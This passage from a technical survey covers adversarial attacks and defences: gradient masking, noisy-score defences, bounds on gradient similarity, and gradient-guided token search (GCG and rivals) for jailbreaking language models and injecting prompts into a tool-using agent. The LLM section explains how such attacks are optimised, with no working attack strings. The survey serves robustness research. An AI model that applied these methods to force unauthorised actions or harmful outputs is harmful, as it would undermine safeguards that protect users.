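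An attacker could also ignore the target's gradients and use those of the ordinary network. The reinforcement-trained network was 48.84% accurate on adversarial inputs made with its own gradients, but only 8.29% accurate on those made with the ordinary network's gradients. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning hides adversarial inputs without removing them.

The version that combines reinforcement learning with adversarial training has an advantage that does not depend on the attack. Its accuracy was 36.27% under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training, and 32.41% compared with 19.55% in the Square Attack column. Against inputs made on the ordinary network, it was 30.88% compared with 9.53%. This looks like real robustness, although the cause is less clear.

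Reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the training data and ordinary training for 100, so the reinforcement-learning network also saw far more adversarial images. The adversarial training was also weak, using single-step attacks with a budget of 3/255. The advantage was much smaller on harder data, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the reinforcement-learning network did slightly worse under Auto-PGD, at 17.95% compared with 19.02%.

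### Kernel machines and a rippled loss

A kernel machine classifies an input by measuring its similarity to every training example and adding up the examples' contributions. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that these models often withstand attacks better than neural networks. To check whether masked gradients explained this, they compared PGD with SPSA.

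PGD was the stronger attack on every kind of model except a classifier that uses many random waves to approximate the Laplacian kernel, a standard measure of similarity. The table shows accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, for this classifier and for one that uses the exact kernel.

| ℓ∞ budget | Exact kernel, PGD | Exact kernel, SPSA | Random waves, PGD | Random waves, SPSA |
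|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.62% | 92.62% | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 8/255 | 86.67% | 89.73% | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 69.53% | 83.35% | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 40/255 | 13.52% | 61.42% | 71.15% | 8.07% |

At large budgets, the approximation would look much more robust than the exact machine if tested only with PGD, but SPSA shows that it is much less robust.

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the waves' frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, they come from a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces extremely high values. A fast wave adds little to the loss but a lot to its slope. Consider a loss of one variable,

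L(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

Suppose the loss is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term shifts the loss by at most 0.01, so the loss rises with x over any distance greater than 0.02. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which is negative at about 47% of points. At those points, an attacker who follows the exact gradient to increase the loss moves in the wrong direction. A central difference with h = 0.1 always gives a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, because the sine term changes the difference in loss by at most 0.02, which is then divided by 2h = 0.2.

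A gradient-free attack can beat a gradient-based one when the exact gradient describes the loss over too small a neighbourhood. An attacker who knows the model's weights can get the same benefit by averaging the true gradient over random nearby points, which gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss.

The other models' results are reassuring but don't rule out masking. SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per step and was far weaker than PGD on the exact Laplacian machine, so it could miss moderate masking. Yadav and colleagues also used cross-entropy for all these attacks, and a flat loss would have weakened both PGD and SPSA.

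### Defences aimed at estimation

A model's owner can also try to stop attackers who depend on queries. The simplest defence is to add random noise to the scores. Suppose every loss value that the attacker computes contains independent noise with standard deviation τ, and the attacker takes a central difference with a step of length δ along a unit vector u:

1. The measured difference is L(x + δu) + n₁ − L(x − δu) − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two noise values.
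2. Variances of independent values add, so n₁ − n₂ has variance 2τ² and standard deviation √2 τ.
3. Dividing by 2δ gives the error in the slope:

τ / (√2 δ).

For the small network, let τ = 0.01. The true slope for x₂ is −0.076. With a step of 0.1, noise causes an error of about 0.071, so a single estimate has about a one in seven chance of having the wrong sign. With a step of 1, the error from noise falls to 0.007. The longer step adds a bias of about 0.010 because the loss is curved, but the estimate remains clearly negative. The attacker would have to average 100 pairs of queries at a step of 0.1 to reduce the noise as much.

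In high dimensions, noise does more damage because the slope along a random direction is so small. With q random directions at right angles, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

(q/d) / (1 + dτ² / (2δ²‖g‖²)).

Without noise this is q/d, as before. The expression in the denominator is therefore the factor by which noise multiplies the number of directions needed for a given accuracy. Take Inception v3, with 268,203 inputs, and suppose that its gradient has length 1:

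| Noise τ | Step δ | Directions needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 55 times |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4.4 times |

A step of length 2, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about one level out of 255. Noise can therefore greatly increase the work an attack needs if its settings are poorly chosen, but an attacker who notices the noise and lengthens the step needs much less. If designers test a defence only against standard settings, much of its success may be due to those settings.

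The noise has to be new for every query. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defense adds a fixed random vector to the output, an attacker can discover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one. A constant added to the loss is even less useful against central differences, because subtraction removes it.

Direct search is also vulnerable to noise, since it compares the loss before and after a change. If each measurement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ and the true difference is √2 τ, the attacker makes the wrong choice about 16% of the time. An attacker who stores the highest loss seen so far may also reject real improvements, because noise has probably inflated the stored value. Measuring the current image again before each comparison avoids this but takes an extra query. Large changes, such as those in Square Attack, tend to move the loss further, which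 makes their effect easier to distinguish from noise.

Adding noise to scores can also change the predicted class when two classes are close. Random logit scaling avoids this by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number. This preserves their order, and therefore the model's accuracy, but changes the probabilities from query to query. If the factor has mean 1 and standard deviation s, a margin loss of m has noise with standard deviation s|m|. The error in a central difference is then about s|m| / (√2 δ), which shrinks as the image approaches the decision boundary, where m is zero.

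If a service scales all the logits by the same factor and returns at least three accurate scores, an attacker can remove the scaling. Differences between log-probabilities equal differences between the scaled logits, and dividing one difference by another, as the DLR loss does, cancels the factor. An evaluation that uses only cross-entropy or margin losses would overstate how much the scaling protects the model.

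Label-only attacks do not need the scores. Randomly scaling the scores never changes the predicted class, so HopSkipJump works exactly as it does on the undefended model. On a flat boundary, it needs about 1.6 times as many directions as an attacker with clean scores, plus the queries needed to find the boundary. A score-based attacker has a reason to switch to a label-only attack if noise or scaling increases the queries they need by much more than this.

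A surrogate model also reduces the effect of noisy scores. On Inception v3, if the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's, the slope along it is about 52 times as steep as the slope along a typical random direction, so the same noise is about 52 times smaller relative to the slope. An attacker who relies entirely on transfer makes no queries, so noisy scores cannot affect the attack.

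These defences do nothing against an attacker with white-box access, who has the network's weights and can run it without the step that alters the scores. Even if that step stays in place, the noise it adds has zero derivative because it does not depend on the input. Multiplying the scores by a random positive factor changes the length of the margin loss's gradient but not its direction, and a sign step does not depend on the length.

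The defences can still be worthwhile for a service that keeps its weights secret and charges for queries or limits their number, because an attack that needs 50 times as many queries may cost too much or exceed the limit. This reasoning does not apply to a model whose weights are available. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, and note that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

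## Do gradients help when the input is text?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces every token with its embedding. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding. In an image, the attacker can follow the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but a short step from one token's embedding almost always ends at a point that belongs to no token. An attacker who submits text must therefore move all the way to another token's embedding, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point.

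The perturbation budget also changes, usually from ε to a limit on how many tokens the attacker may add or replace. Even a small limit allows a huge number of possible attacks, because 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹²⁵ sequences.

### Forecasting the effect of a swap

The usual workaround is to represent each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The token's embedding is then the sum of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by these entries. Backpropagation can differentiate this sum, so it gives the slope of the loss with respect to every entry. *HotFlip* (2017) used such slopes to estimate which single-character change would most increase a text classifier's loss.

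Swapping token a for token v lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises v's from 0 to 1. *White-to-Black* (2019) writes the swap as a vector with −1 in one position and 1 in the other. The inner product of this vector with the one-hot gradient is a linear forecast of the change in loss. By the chain rule, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, work through, the forecast equals

∇ₑL · (e_v − e_a),

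where e_a and e_v are the two tokens' embeddings and ∇ₑL is the gradient with respect to the current embedding. This is the same first-order expansion as for images, except that the vocabulary fixes the possible steps. One forward and one backward pass give the forecast for every swap at every position. With 20 positions and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama-2, an open model from 2023, that is about 640,000 forecasts.

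Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this kind, uses the forecast to shortlist swaps and the true loss to choose among them. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) define the loss as the negative log-probability of a chosen reply, which the attacker minimises. At each step, GCG shortlists the replacements with the best forecasts at every position and draws a random batch from the shortlist. It then computes the true loss for each candidate in the batch and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so a wrong forecast only wastes a check. With 256 replacements for each of 20 positions, the shortlist has 5,120 swaps, and a typical batch has 512.

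An attack's success depends heavily on how it uses the gradient's forecasts. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then checks them exactly, as GCG does, but only at one position chosen in advance. On the open model Vicuna, Zou and colleagues got the exact target output in 25% of cases with AutoPrompt and 88% with GCG. Two other gradient-based methods, PEZ and GBDA, never produced it.

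### Why the forecast can pick the wrong token

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 3). The attacker wants to minimise the loss

L(e) = (e₁ − 1)² + e₂²,

and the text currently contains A, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0).

| Swap | Distance between embeddings | Forecast change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
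| A to C | 3.6 | −4 | +9 |

The forecast ranks C first, but C raises the loss from 1 to 10, while B lowers it to 0. For this loss, the forecast's error is the squared distance between the current token's embedding and its replacement's, which is 1 for B and 13 for C. An attacker who changes pixels could take a shorter step in C's direction, but here no token lies between the current one and C. Checking the true loss shows that B is better only if B is also in the batch, and a one-token shortlist would contain only C.

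Xu and colleagues point out that the forecast depends on both direction and distance, so a distant token can score well even if it lies far from the best direction. They therefore shortlist tokens by the cosine between the swap and the direction of steepest descent, then favour those with larger forecast gains. The cosine is 1 for B and 0.55 for C, so this rule prefers B. The rule does not help if the distant token lies in the right direction. If C's embedding were (3, 0), both cosines would be 1 and the second stage would favour C, although swapping to it would raise the loss from 1 to 4.

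In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how good the forecasts are on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Their objective was a harmless one, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best forecasts, a token's rank only weakly predicted whether swapping it in would help, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better forecasts helped more often. The forecasts also underrated some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

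The gradient is therefore noisy but still informative, and its usefulness seems to depend on the objective. Across 486 features, GCG did better than BEAST, a gradient-free search, on features in the model's early layers, while BEAST did slightly better on those in the last layers. This is possibly because fewer layers separate the input from an early feature, which makes the linear prediction more accurate. However, the two attacks differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using gradients.

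### Replacing the gradient with chance

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) tested the gradient's effect by comparing two versions of GCG that differed only in where their candidates came from. One drew them from the gradient shortlist and the other from randomly chosen tokens. Both used GCG's exact checks on 512 candidates per step, adjusted 20 tokens over 500 steps and started from the same random tokens. The test covered 50 examples in which the attacker wanted the model to print a fixed word.

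Both versions reached about the same best loss on average. When Pandya and colleagues averaged several runs per example, the gradient version's best loss was 0.2 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across examples. The average loss curves also stayed close throughout the search. With 50 examples, the 95% margin of error on the mean difference is about 0.7, so the test rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. The true advantage could be as high as 0.9, which would make the target output more than twice as likely, since the loss is a negative log-probability.

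*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested the same substitution in a harder setting. The target, Qwen3-4B, acted as an agent with simulated tools such as email and messaging, and an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific unauthorised action. Attacks using random candidates succeeded about 33% of the time, and those using gradient-guided candidates about 25%. With four attempts per task, at least one succeeded on about 67% of tasks with random candidates and 50% with gradient-guided ones. The two domains tested have 40 task pairs in total, so this second difference is at most about seven pairs and could be due to chance.

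Hofer and colleagues cite a third comparison as support. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which swaps random tokens and keeps the best result. The basic form of RAILS was about as successful as GCG on Llama-2-7B when both used the same loss and number of evaluations.

| Study | Model | Tokens adjusted | Loss evaluations | Result with gradient | Result with random swaps |
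|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | Not specified | 20 | 256,000 | Best loss lower by 0.2 | – |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 20 | 250,000 | 45 ± 5% success | 42 ± 4% success |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 30 | 204,800 | About 25% success | About 33% success |

The full RAILS method reached 80% in the same test, but the increase came from changes to the loss and to how it selected its final candidates, neither of which depends on avoiding gradients. The comparison is also too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either method. The success rates that Nurlanov and colleagues report for RAILS in their main results are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that they used 41 test requests.

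The three studies are not fully independent either, because Hofer and colleagues built their GCG code on Pandya and colleagues' version. A flaw in how that code uses the gradient could have affected both studies. RAILS is useful because it reached a similar result on another model and task.

Hofer and colleagues also found that an attack in which another language model writes the text had a 44.6% success rate on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG. This is only weak evidence about whether gradients help, because the attack also differs from GCG in writing whole passages instead of swapping tokens one at a time.

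If random swaps work as well as gradient-guided ones, an attacker needs only score access, because the random version uses only the loss. But at the budgets in the table, a single attack would take more than 200,000 queries, far more than a typical image attack needs, and a commercial service could charge for them or notice them.

### Evidence in the gradient's favour

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that better use of the gradient can help. On Llama-2-7B, ranking first by direction raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Both versions adjusted 20 tokens and used batches of 256 candidates. Adding the new method's random sampling to ordinary GCG left the success rate at 55%, so the sampling alone does not explain the gain.

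This evidence is weaker than it looks. All the success rates in the test are multiples of 5%, which suggests that it used 20 requests, so the improvement may amount to two more successes. The test also compared two ways of using the gradient without including a random shortlist, so both might do no better than chance. Changing the loss function had a much larger effect, raising success from 65% to 100% with the same ranking rule.

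*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests GCG and an attack called RandomToken on classifiers built from language models, which judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The table shows success rates before any defence and after R2D2, a form of adversarial training.

| Model | GCG, undefended | RandomToken, undefended | GCG, after R2D2 | RandomToken, after R2D2 |
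|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 93% | 58% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 98% | 35% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 73% | 19% | 5% |

Random text fooled two of the undefended classifiers almost every time, so no method could do much better. After adversarial training, the gap between GCG and random text was wide, and GCG was the stronger attack in 11 of the 12 combinations of four defences and three models. The exception was Qwen-2.5-3B with the defence that He and colleagues propose, where RandomToken succeeded 38% of the time and GCG 26%. They suggest that random text exploited a bias towards one of the two classes.

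RandomToken repeatedly draws new random tokens for the added text, whereas GCG improves its text one swap at a time. The gap between them therefore reflects both GCG's use of the gradient and its step-by-step search. Pandya and colleagues' result suggests that the search could account for much of the gap.

The same caution applies to the random baseline that Ciosek and colleagues used when they tested gradient prediction. The baseline was a single random string with no search, which they note is not the same as running GCG with random candidates. On Qwen2.5-3B, it succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests, while GCG succeeded on about half. Their comparison of predicted and exact gradients is more informative. On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, using predicted gradients again did not measurably lower GCG's success rate, which was 69% with predicted gradients and 60% with exact ones.

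### Do the results conflict?

These studies mostly test different things. The three controlled comparisons measure whether a gradient shortlist beats random swaps when both get the same number of checks. Xu and colleagues compare one gradient shortlist with another, and He and colleagues compare a guided search with random text. GCG could therefore easily beat random text even if its gradient adds almost nothing over random swaps.

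Cardoso and colleagues' finding that the forecast does carry information is harder to reconcile, but the number of candidates may explain it. Suppose that one possible swap in a hundred is good, and that the gradient shortlist doubles this share. A random batch of 512 contains at least one good swap 99% of the time, so the shortlist can hardly improve on it. With a batch of 32, the size Cardoso and colleagues used, the chance is 28% for random swaps and 48% for the shortlist. Equal results with hundreds of candidates per step therefore do not prove that the gradient is uninformative, because the attacker may simply be testing enough swaps to find a good one without it.

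The controlled comparisons all used between 200,000 and 256,000 evaluations, so they don't show whether the gradient helps an attacker limited to far fewer. In the two comparisons that name their models, the models have 4 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The classifier results might change with a random shortlist, because a classifier's loss depends on a single decision, while GCG's usual loss depends on a whole sequence of output tokens.

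## Does a bound on gradient similarity also hold for an attacker who negates the loss?

Suppose that two models are known to have similar input gradients. An attacker reverses the sign of the loss, so it isn't obvious that the similarity still counts under attack. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. At every input, the two gradients g₁ and g₂ are at most η apart in ℓ2 distance, or have a cosine of at least s.
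2. An attacker minimises −L instead of L.
3. Negation reverses both gradients, so their distance and cosine stay the same.
4. Attacks follow gradients, either computed or estimated, so the same attacks work on both models.

The parts of this argument appear in published work, but apparently no paper states all of it. *TRS* (2021) comes closest. It defines the similarity of two models as the lowest and highest cosine between their loss gradients over all inputs and labels. It does not need step 3 because it defines attacks using the loss itself, not its negative.

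### Reversing one sign or both

Step 3 is exact. For any two vectors,

‖(−g₁) − (−g₂)‖ = ‖g₁ − g₂‖ and cos(−g₁, −g₂) = cos(g₁, g₂).

The first equation holds in every norm. The smoothness β is also the same for L and −L, since it limits how fast the gradient changes, and negating the loss does not affect that rate.

For example, the small network's gradient at (1, 2) is (−0.038, −0.076). A copy whose second hidden unit has weights (0.6, 0.9) instead of (0.5, 1) has the gradient (−0.050, −0.075) at the same point. The two gradients are 0.012 apart and have a cosine of 0.992, and negating both changes neither figure. If we negate only the first, the distance rises to 0.174 and the cosine becomes −0.992.

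Negating one gradient turns a cosine similarity of at least s into one of at most −s. It also turns an upper bound of η on the distance between the two gradients into a lower bound of 2‖g₁‖ − η.

This mistake is easy to make because papers use different sign conventions. Demontis and colleagues have the attacker maximise the loss. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) have the attacker minimise a quantity that is large when the model classifies the input correctly, such as the negative cross-entropy. For targeted attacks, they suggest replacing the true label with the target label and minimising the same quantity. Taken literally, that would push the prediction away from the target, so the sign has to change too.

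Comparing one paper's gradient with another's negated gradient would make the pair of models that is easiest to attack together look like the hardest. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) shows that if the cosine between two models' gradients is −1, any small step that raises one model's loss lowers the other's, so no one-step attack can fool both. Gradients at right angles don't give this protection, because a step along their average raises both losses.

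### Distance and cosine are different promises

A bound on distance implies a bound on cosine only if the gradient is long enough. If η is less than ‖g₁‖, the angle between the gradients is largest when g₂ lies on a tangent from the origin to the circle of radius η around the tip of g₁. The sine of that angle is η/‖g₁‖, so

cos(g₁, g₂) ≥ √(1 − η²/‖g₁‖²).

If η is half the gradient's length, the cosine is at least 0.87. *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar conversion for an approximate gradient and also has to assume a minimum gradient length.

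If η exceeds ‖g₁‖, the bound allows the second gradient to point in any direction. This can happen even when η is small. Suppose two binary classifiers each assign probability 0.999 to the correct class, and their margin losses have gradients of length 1 in opposite directions. Cross-entropy multiplies those gradients by 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, so the cross-entropy gradients are only 0.002 apart, although their cosine is −1.

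A bound on the cosine similarity of two gradients does not bound the distance between them. For example, g and 100g have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 99‖g‖ apart.

### A guarantee for every attack

Step 4 is a common premise. *Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-world Robustness for Deep Networks* (2022) describes score-based attacks as estimating the gradient with directional derivatives or random search, and proposes a defence that disturbs the estimate. Lindqvist and Izmailov's defence relied on a stronger version of the same premise. But Square Attack does not estimate a gradient, and a search can increase a staircase-shaped loss even when the gradient is zero at every point it visits.

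With a bound on distance, the argument can do without step 4. Let D = L₁ − L₂ be the difference between the two losses. Its gradient is g₁ − g₂, which has length at most η, so D changes by at most η‖δ‖ along the straight line from x to x + δ. Therefore

L₂(x + δ) − L₂(x) ≥ L₁(x + δ) − L₁(x) − η‖δ‖.

This holds for any δ, whether the attacker found it by backpropagation, queries or random search. It doesn't require the loss to be smooth, so it also holds for ReLU networks, whose loss has corners.

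Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the gains from any given change differ by at most ηε between the two models, so the best change for the first model comes within 2ηε of the best possible gain on the second. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a change to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so the two gains differ by at most 1.74η.

The bound on η must hold along the whole line, including points the attack never visits. For text, the line between two token embeddings passes through points that correspond to no token. Two language models also usually have different embedding spaces, so their gradients cannot be subtracted directly.

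A cosine bound gives no such guarantee. For example, two losses could peak at the same point on a line, with the first rising by 10 and then falling by 1, and the second rising by 1 and then falling by 10. Their slopes have the same sign on each side of the peak, so the cosine is 1 everywhere except at the peak. A small step towards the peak raises both losses, but a search that jumps from the start of the line to the end raises the first loss by 9 and lowers the second by 9.

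### A higher loss is not yet a wrong answer

Two models can make different mistakes even when the distance is zero. If we subtract 3 from the small network's score at every input, the margin loss keeps the same gradients, so η is 0 and the cosine is 1. With a budget of 1.2, an attacker can raise the original network's score to 0.9, which fools it, but the altered network's score reaches only −2.1.

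Label-only attacks are particularly sensitive to such a shift because they measure where the label changes, and the shift moves the decision boundary. At a point on the original network's boundary, the altered network's score is −3, so the altered network assigns the same label to all points reached by small random steps from there.

Negation also weakens the link between the loss and the number of errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) explains that training uses losses such as cross-entropy because they are differentiable upper bounds on the classification error. Minimizing an upper bound limits the error, but maximizing it doesn't necessarily increase the error. For example, if the first of three classes is the true one, probabilities of 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30 give a correct prediction with a cross-entropy loss of 0.94, while probabilities of 0.49, 0.51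 and 0 give a wrong prediction with a lower loss of 0.71.

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that attacks made on a surrogate generally come with no guarantee of success on the target. To derive such a guarantee from a gradient bound, the attacker would also need to know how much the target's loss or margin must rise for the attack to succeed, and show that the bound guarantees at least that large a rise.

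### One gradient step

For a single step, it is enough to know how far apart the gradients are at the starting point. Suppose the attacker moves a distance ε along g₁, under an ℓ2 budget:

1. The slope of L₂ in that direction is g₂·g₁/‖g₁‖.
2. Write g₂ as g₁ + (g₂ − g₁). The first part contributes ‖g₁‖ to the slope, and the second lowers it by at most η.
3. If L₂ has smoothness β, curvature can reduce the gain by at most βε²/2.

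The second model's loss therefore rises by at least

ε(‖g₁‖ − η) − βε²/2.

With a cosine bound, the corresponding figure is εs‖g₂‖ − βε²/2. This adds a curvature term to the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues.

For the small network and its copy, ‖g₁‖ is 0.085 and η is 0.012. With ε = 0.5, the linear part contributes a rise of at least 0.036. Along this step β is about 0.14, so curvature could reduce this by up to 0.017, leaving a guaranteed rise of 0.019. The copy's loss rises by 0.057, from 0.087 to 0.144, because curvature increases the loss here.

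Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker steps along the signs of g₁. To first order, the second loss rises by ε times g₂·sign(g₁), and

g₂·sign(g₁) ≥ ‖g₁‖₁ − ‖g₁ − g₂‖₁ ≥ ‖g₂‖₁ − 2‖g₁ − g₂‖₁.

The best sign step for the second model would gain ε‖g₂‖₁, and using the first model's signs instead reduces that gain by at most 2ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two gradients. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) proves this one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate with the wrong sign reduces the gain by 2ε times the size of the second model's slope there, and when the two models' slopes have different signs, the distance between them is at least the size of either one.

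*Revisiting Distributed Sign-Based Variance Reduction* (Jiang, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses the same inequality to analyse training on many machines, where one of the vectors is an estimate of the true gradient. Both papers minimise a loss, but the proof also holds for an attacker who negates it.

Jiang and colleagues also convert the ℓ1 error to an ℓ2 error, which introduces a factor of up to √d. The sign step then loses at most 2ε√d η. For Inception v3, 2√d is large, at about 1,036, but ‖g₂‖₁ also grows with dimension. If the entries of g₂ are roughly Gaussian, ‖g₂‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖g₂‖₂, and the guaranteed linear gain stays positive while η is below about 40% of ‖g₂‖₂.

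A cosine bound can fail for a sign step. Suppose g₁ has one entry of 1,000 and 10,000 entries of 1, while g₂ has the same large entry but 10,000 entries of −1. Their cosine is 0.98, and an ℓ2 step along g₁ achieves 98% of the largest possible linear gain on the second model. A sign step based on g₁ raises every coordinate by ε and changes the second model's loss by (1,000 − 10,000)ε = −9,000ε. The large entry dominates the cosine, but the 10,000 small entries together outweigh it in the sign step.

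### Many steps

Over many steps, small differences between the gradients can send two attacks to different places. Suppose one attacker takes plain gradient steps on the first model and another does the same on the second, starting from the same input. Each step moves the input by α times the current gradient. If the inputs are a distance r apart before a step, then:

1. The difference in position can change the first model's gradient by at most βr.
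2. At the same input, the two models' gradients differ by at most η.
3. After the step, the inputs are therefore at most (1 + αβ)r + αη apart.

Starting from r = 0 and repeating this T times gives a separation of at most

(η/β)((1 + αβ)^T − 1).

*Adaptive Federated Learning in Resource Constrained Edge Computing Systems* (2018) proves this bound for model weights. In federated learning, several devices train copies of a model on their own data, and the bound limits how far one device's weights drift from those that training on all the data would have produced. The paper assumes convex losses, but this proof uses only smoothness and the gap between gradients, so it also applies to inputs and negated losses. Clipping both inputs to the same budget after each step cannot move them further apart, so the bound also holds for projected steps.

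Although the bound is the same for L and −L, the actual paths can behave very differently. Take L₁ = x²/2 and L₂ = x²/2 + 0.01x, whose gradients differ by 0.01 everywhere. With β = 1, α = 0.1 and a start at zero, the distance between the paths is:

| Steps | Lowering the losses | Raising the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 138 |

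When gradient descent minimises both losses, the two paths settle at minima that are 0.01 apart. When gradient ascent maximises them, each step away from the minimum makes the next one longer, and the distance between the paths equals the bound at every step. A proof that two models train similarly may rely on the paths settling at minima, but an attacker who negates the loss may be moving away from them.

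An attack can still work on the other model when the two attackers' paths separate. Suppose the models' losses are x²/2 − 0.01x and x²/2 + 0.01x, and each attacker starts at zero and can move up to 1 in either direction. Gradient ascent takes the first attacker to −1 and the second to 1. But at −1 the second loss is 0.49, almost as high as the 0.51 it reaches at 1. This agrees with the guarantee for every attack, which compares how much the two losses rise at the same input, whatever path led there.

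The path bound does not cover PGD with sign steps. At zero, these two losses have slopes of −0.01 and 0.01, and taking the sign turns that small difference into two full steps in opposite directions. Dividing each gradient by its length, as many ℓ2 attacks do, causes the same problem wherever the gradients are short.

### Estimated gradients

An attacker who samples the loss around x follows the gradient of the smoothed loss. That gradient is the average of the true gradients at the noisy points, so

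‖∇L₁,σ − ∇L₂,σ‖ = ‖E[g₁(x + σu) − g₂(x + σu)]‖ ≤ η.

A bound of η on the distance between two gradients still holds after smoothing at any σ, provided it holds at every point the noise can reach. This is because the average of vectors with length at most η also has length at most η.

Smoothing can also make the gradients much closer than the bound requires. If one loss is the other plus a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x), their slopes can differ by 10, but smoothing with σ = 0.01 removes almost all of that difference. Two models can therefore have very different exact gradients and still respond almost identically to an attack that queries widely spaced points.

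A finite number of samples can enlarge the gap. Suppose the difference between the losses is a straight line with slope η, and the attacker uses the same N random directions for both models. An identity that Berahas and colleagues use to calculate the variance of these estimators gives a typical distance between the two estimates of

η√(1 + (d + 1)/N).

For Inception v3 with 25 pairs of queries, this is about 104η. But each estimate is also about 104 times as long as the gradient it estimates, so the gap is no larger relative to the estimates.

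If each attack draws its own random directions, the estimates differ even when the models are identical. With 25 pairs each, two estimates of the same Inception v3 gradient typically differ by about 146 times the gradient's length and are almost at right angles to each other. Both attacks can still make progress over many steps, so the distance between two estimates is a poor measure of whether the models are vulnerable to the same attack.

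*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares PGD with NES on a compressible network, which is especially sensitive to changes in a few directions. PGD finds these directions very quickly because following them raises the loss fastest, while NES needs samples to find them. Both attacks can therefore use a sensitive direction that two models share.

A cosine bound need not survive smoothing. Suppose the noise reaches just two points with equal probability, and let e₁ and e₂ be unit vectors at right angles:

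| Gradient | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| At the first point | 10e₁ | e₁ |
| At the second point | e₂ | 10e₂ |
| Average | 5e₁ + 0.5e₂ | 0.5e₁ + 5e₂ |

At each point the two models' gradients have a cosine of 1, but their averages have a cosine of 0.2. The larger gradient dominates each model's average, and the two models have their larger gradients at different points. If the second point's gradients were −e₁ and −10e₁ instead, the averages would be 4.5e₁ and −4.5e₁, with a cosine of −1. A cosine bound still holds after smoothing if one model's gradient is the same positive multiple of the other's at every point, but a bound on the angle alone does not ensure that.

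### Search in small steps

A search that takes small random steps keeps a change if the loss rises. The two models disagree about a proposed step when g₁·u and g₂·u have opposite signs. For a random direction u, this happens with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the gradients in degrees:

| Cosine | Angle | Proposals on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 5% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 14% |
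| 0.5 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 47% |

If a step changes the first model's loss by more than η times the step's length, it must change the second model's loss in the same direction. A step with a smaller effect may raise one loss and lower the other, so one search may accept it while the other rejects it. The two searches can then explore different parts of the allowed region, but the guarantee that covers every attack still applies to whatever each of them finds.

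### A bound on a different loss

Step 2 assumes that the attacker minimises the negated training loss, usually cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues report that most current attacks use the negative cross-entropy, the difference of logits (the negated margin loss) or the difference of logits ratio. An attacker can therefore switch to a loss the bound does not cover.

Two models can agree on one loss and disagree completely on another. Suppose both give the true class a probability of 0.7, class A 0.2 and class B 0.1. The table shows how fast each quantity changes as the input moves in one direction:

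| Slope | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of class A | 1 | −1 |
| Logit of class B | 0 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy, true label | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Margin loss | 1 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, target A | −0.8 | 1.2 |

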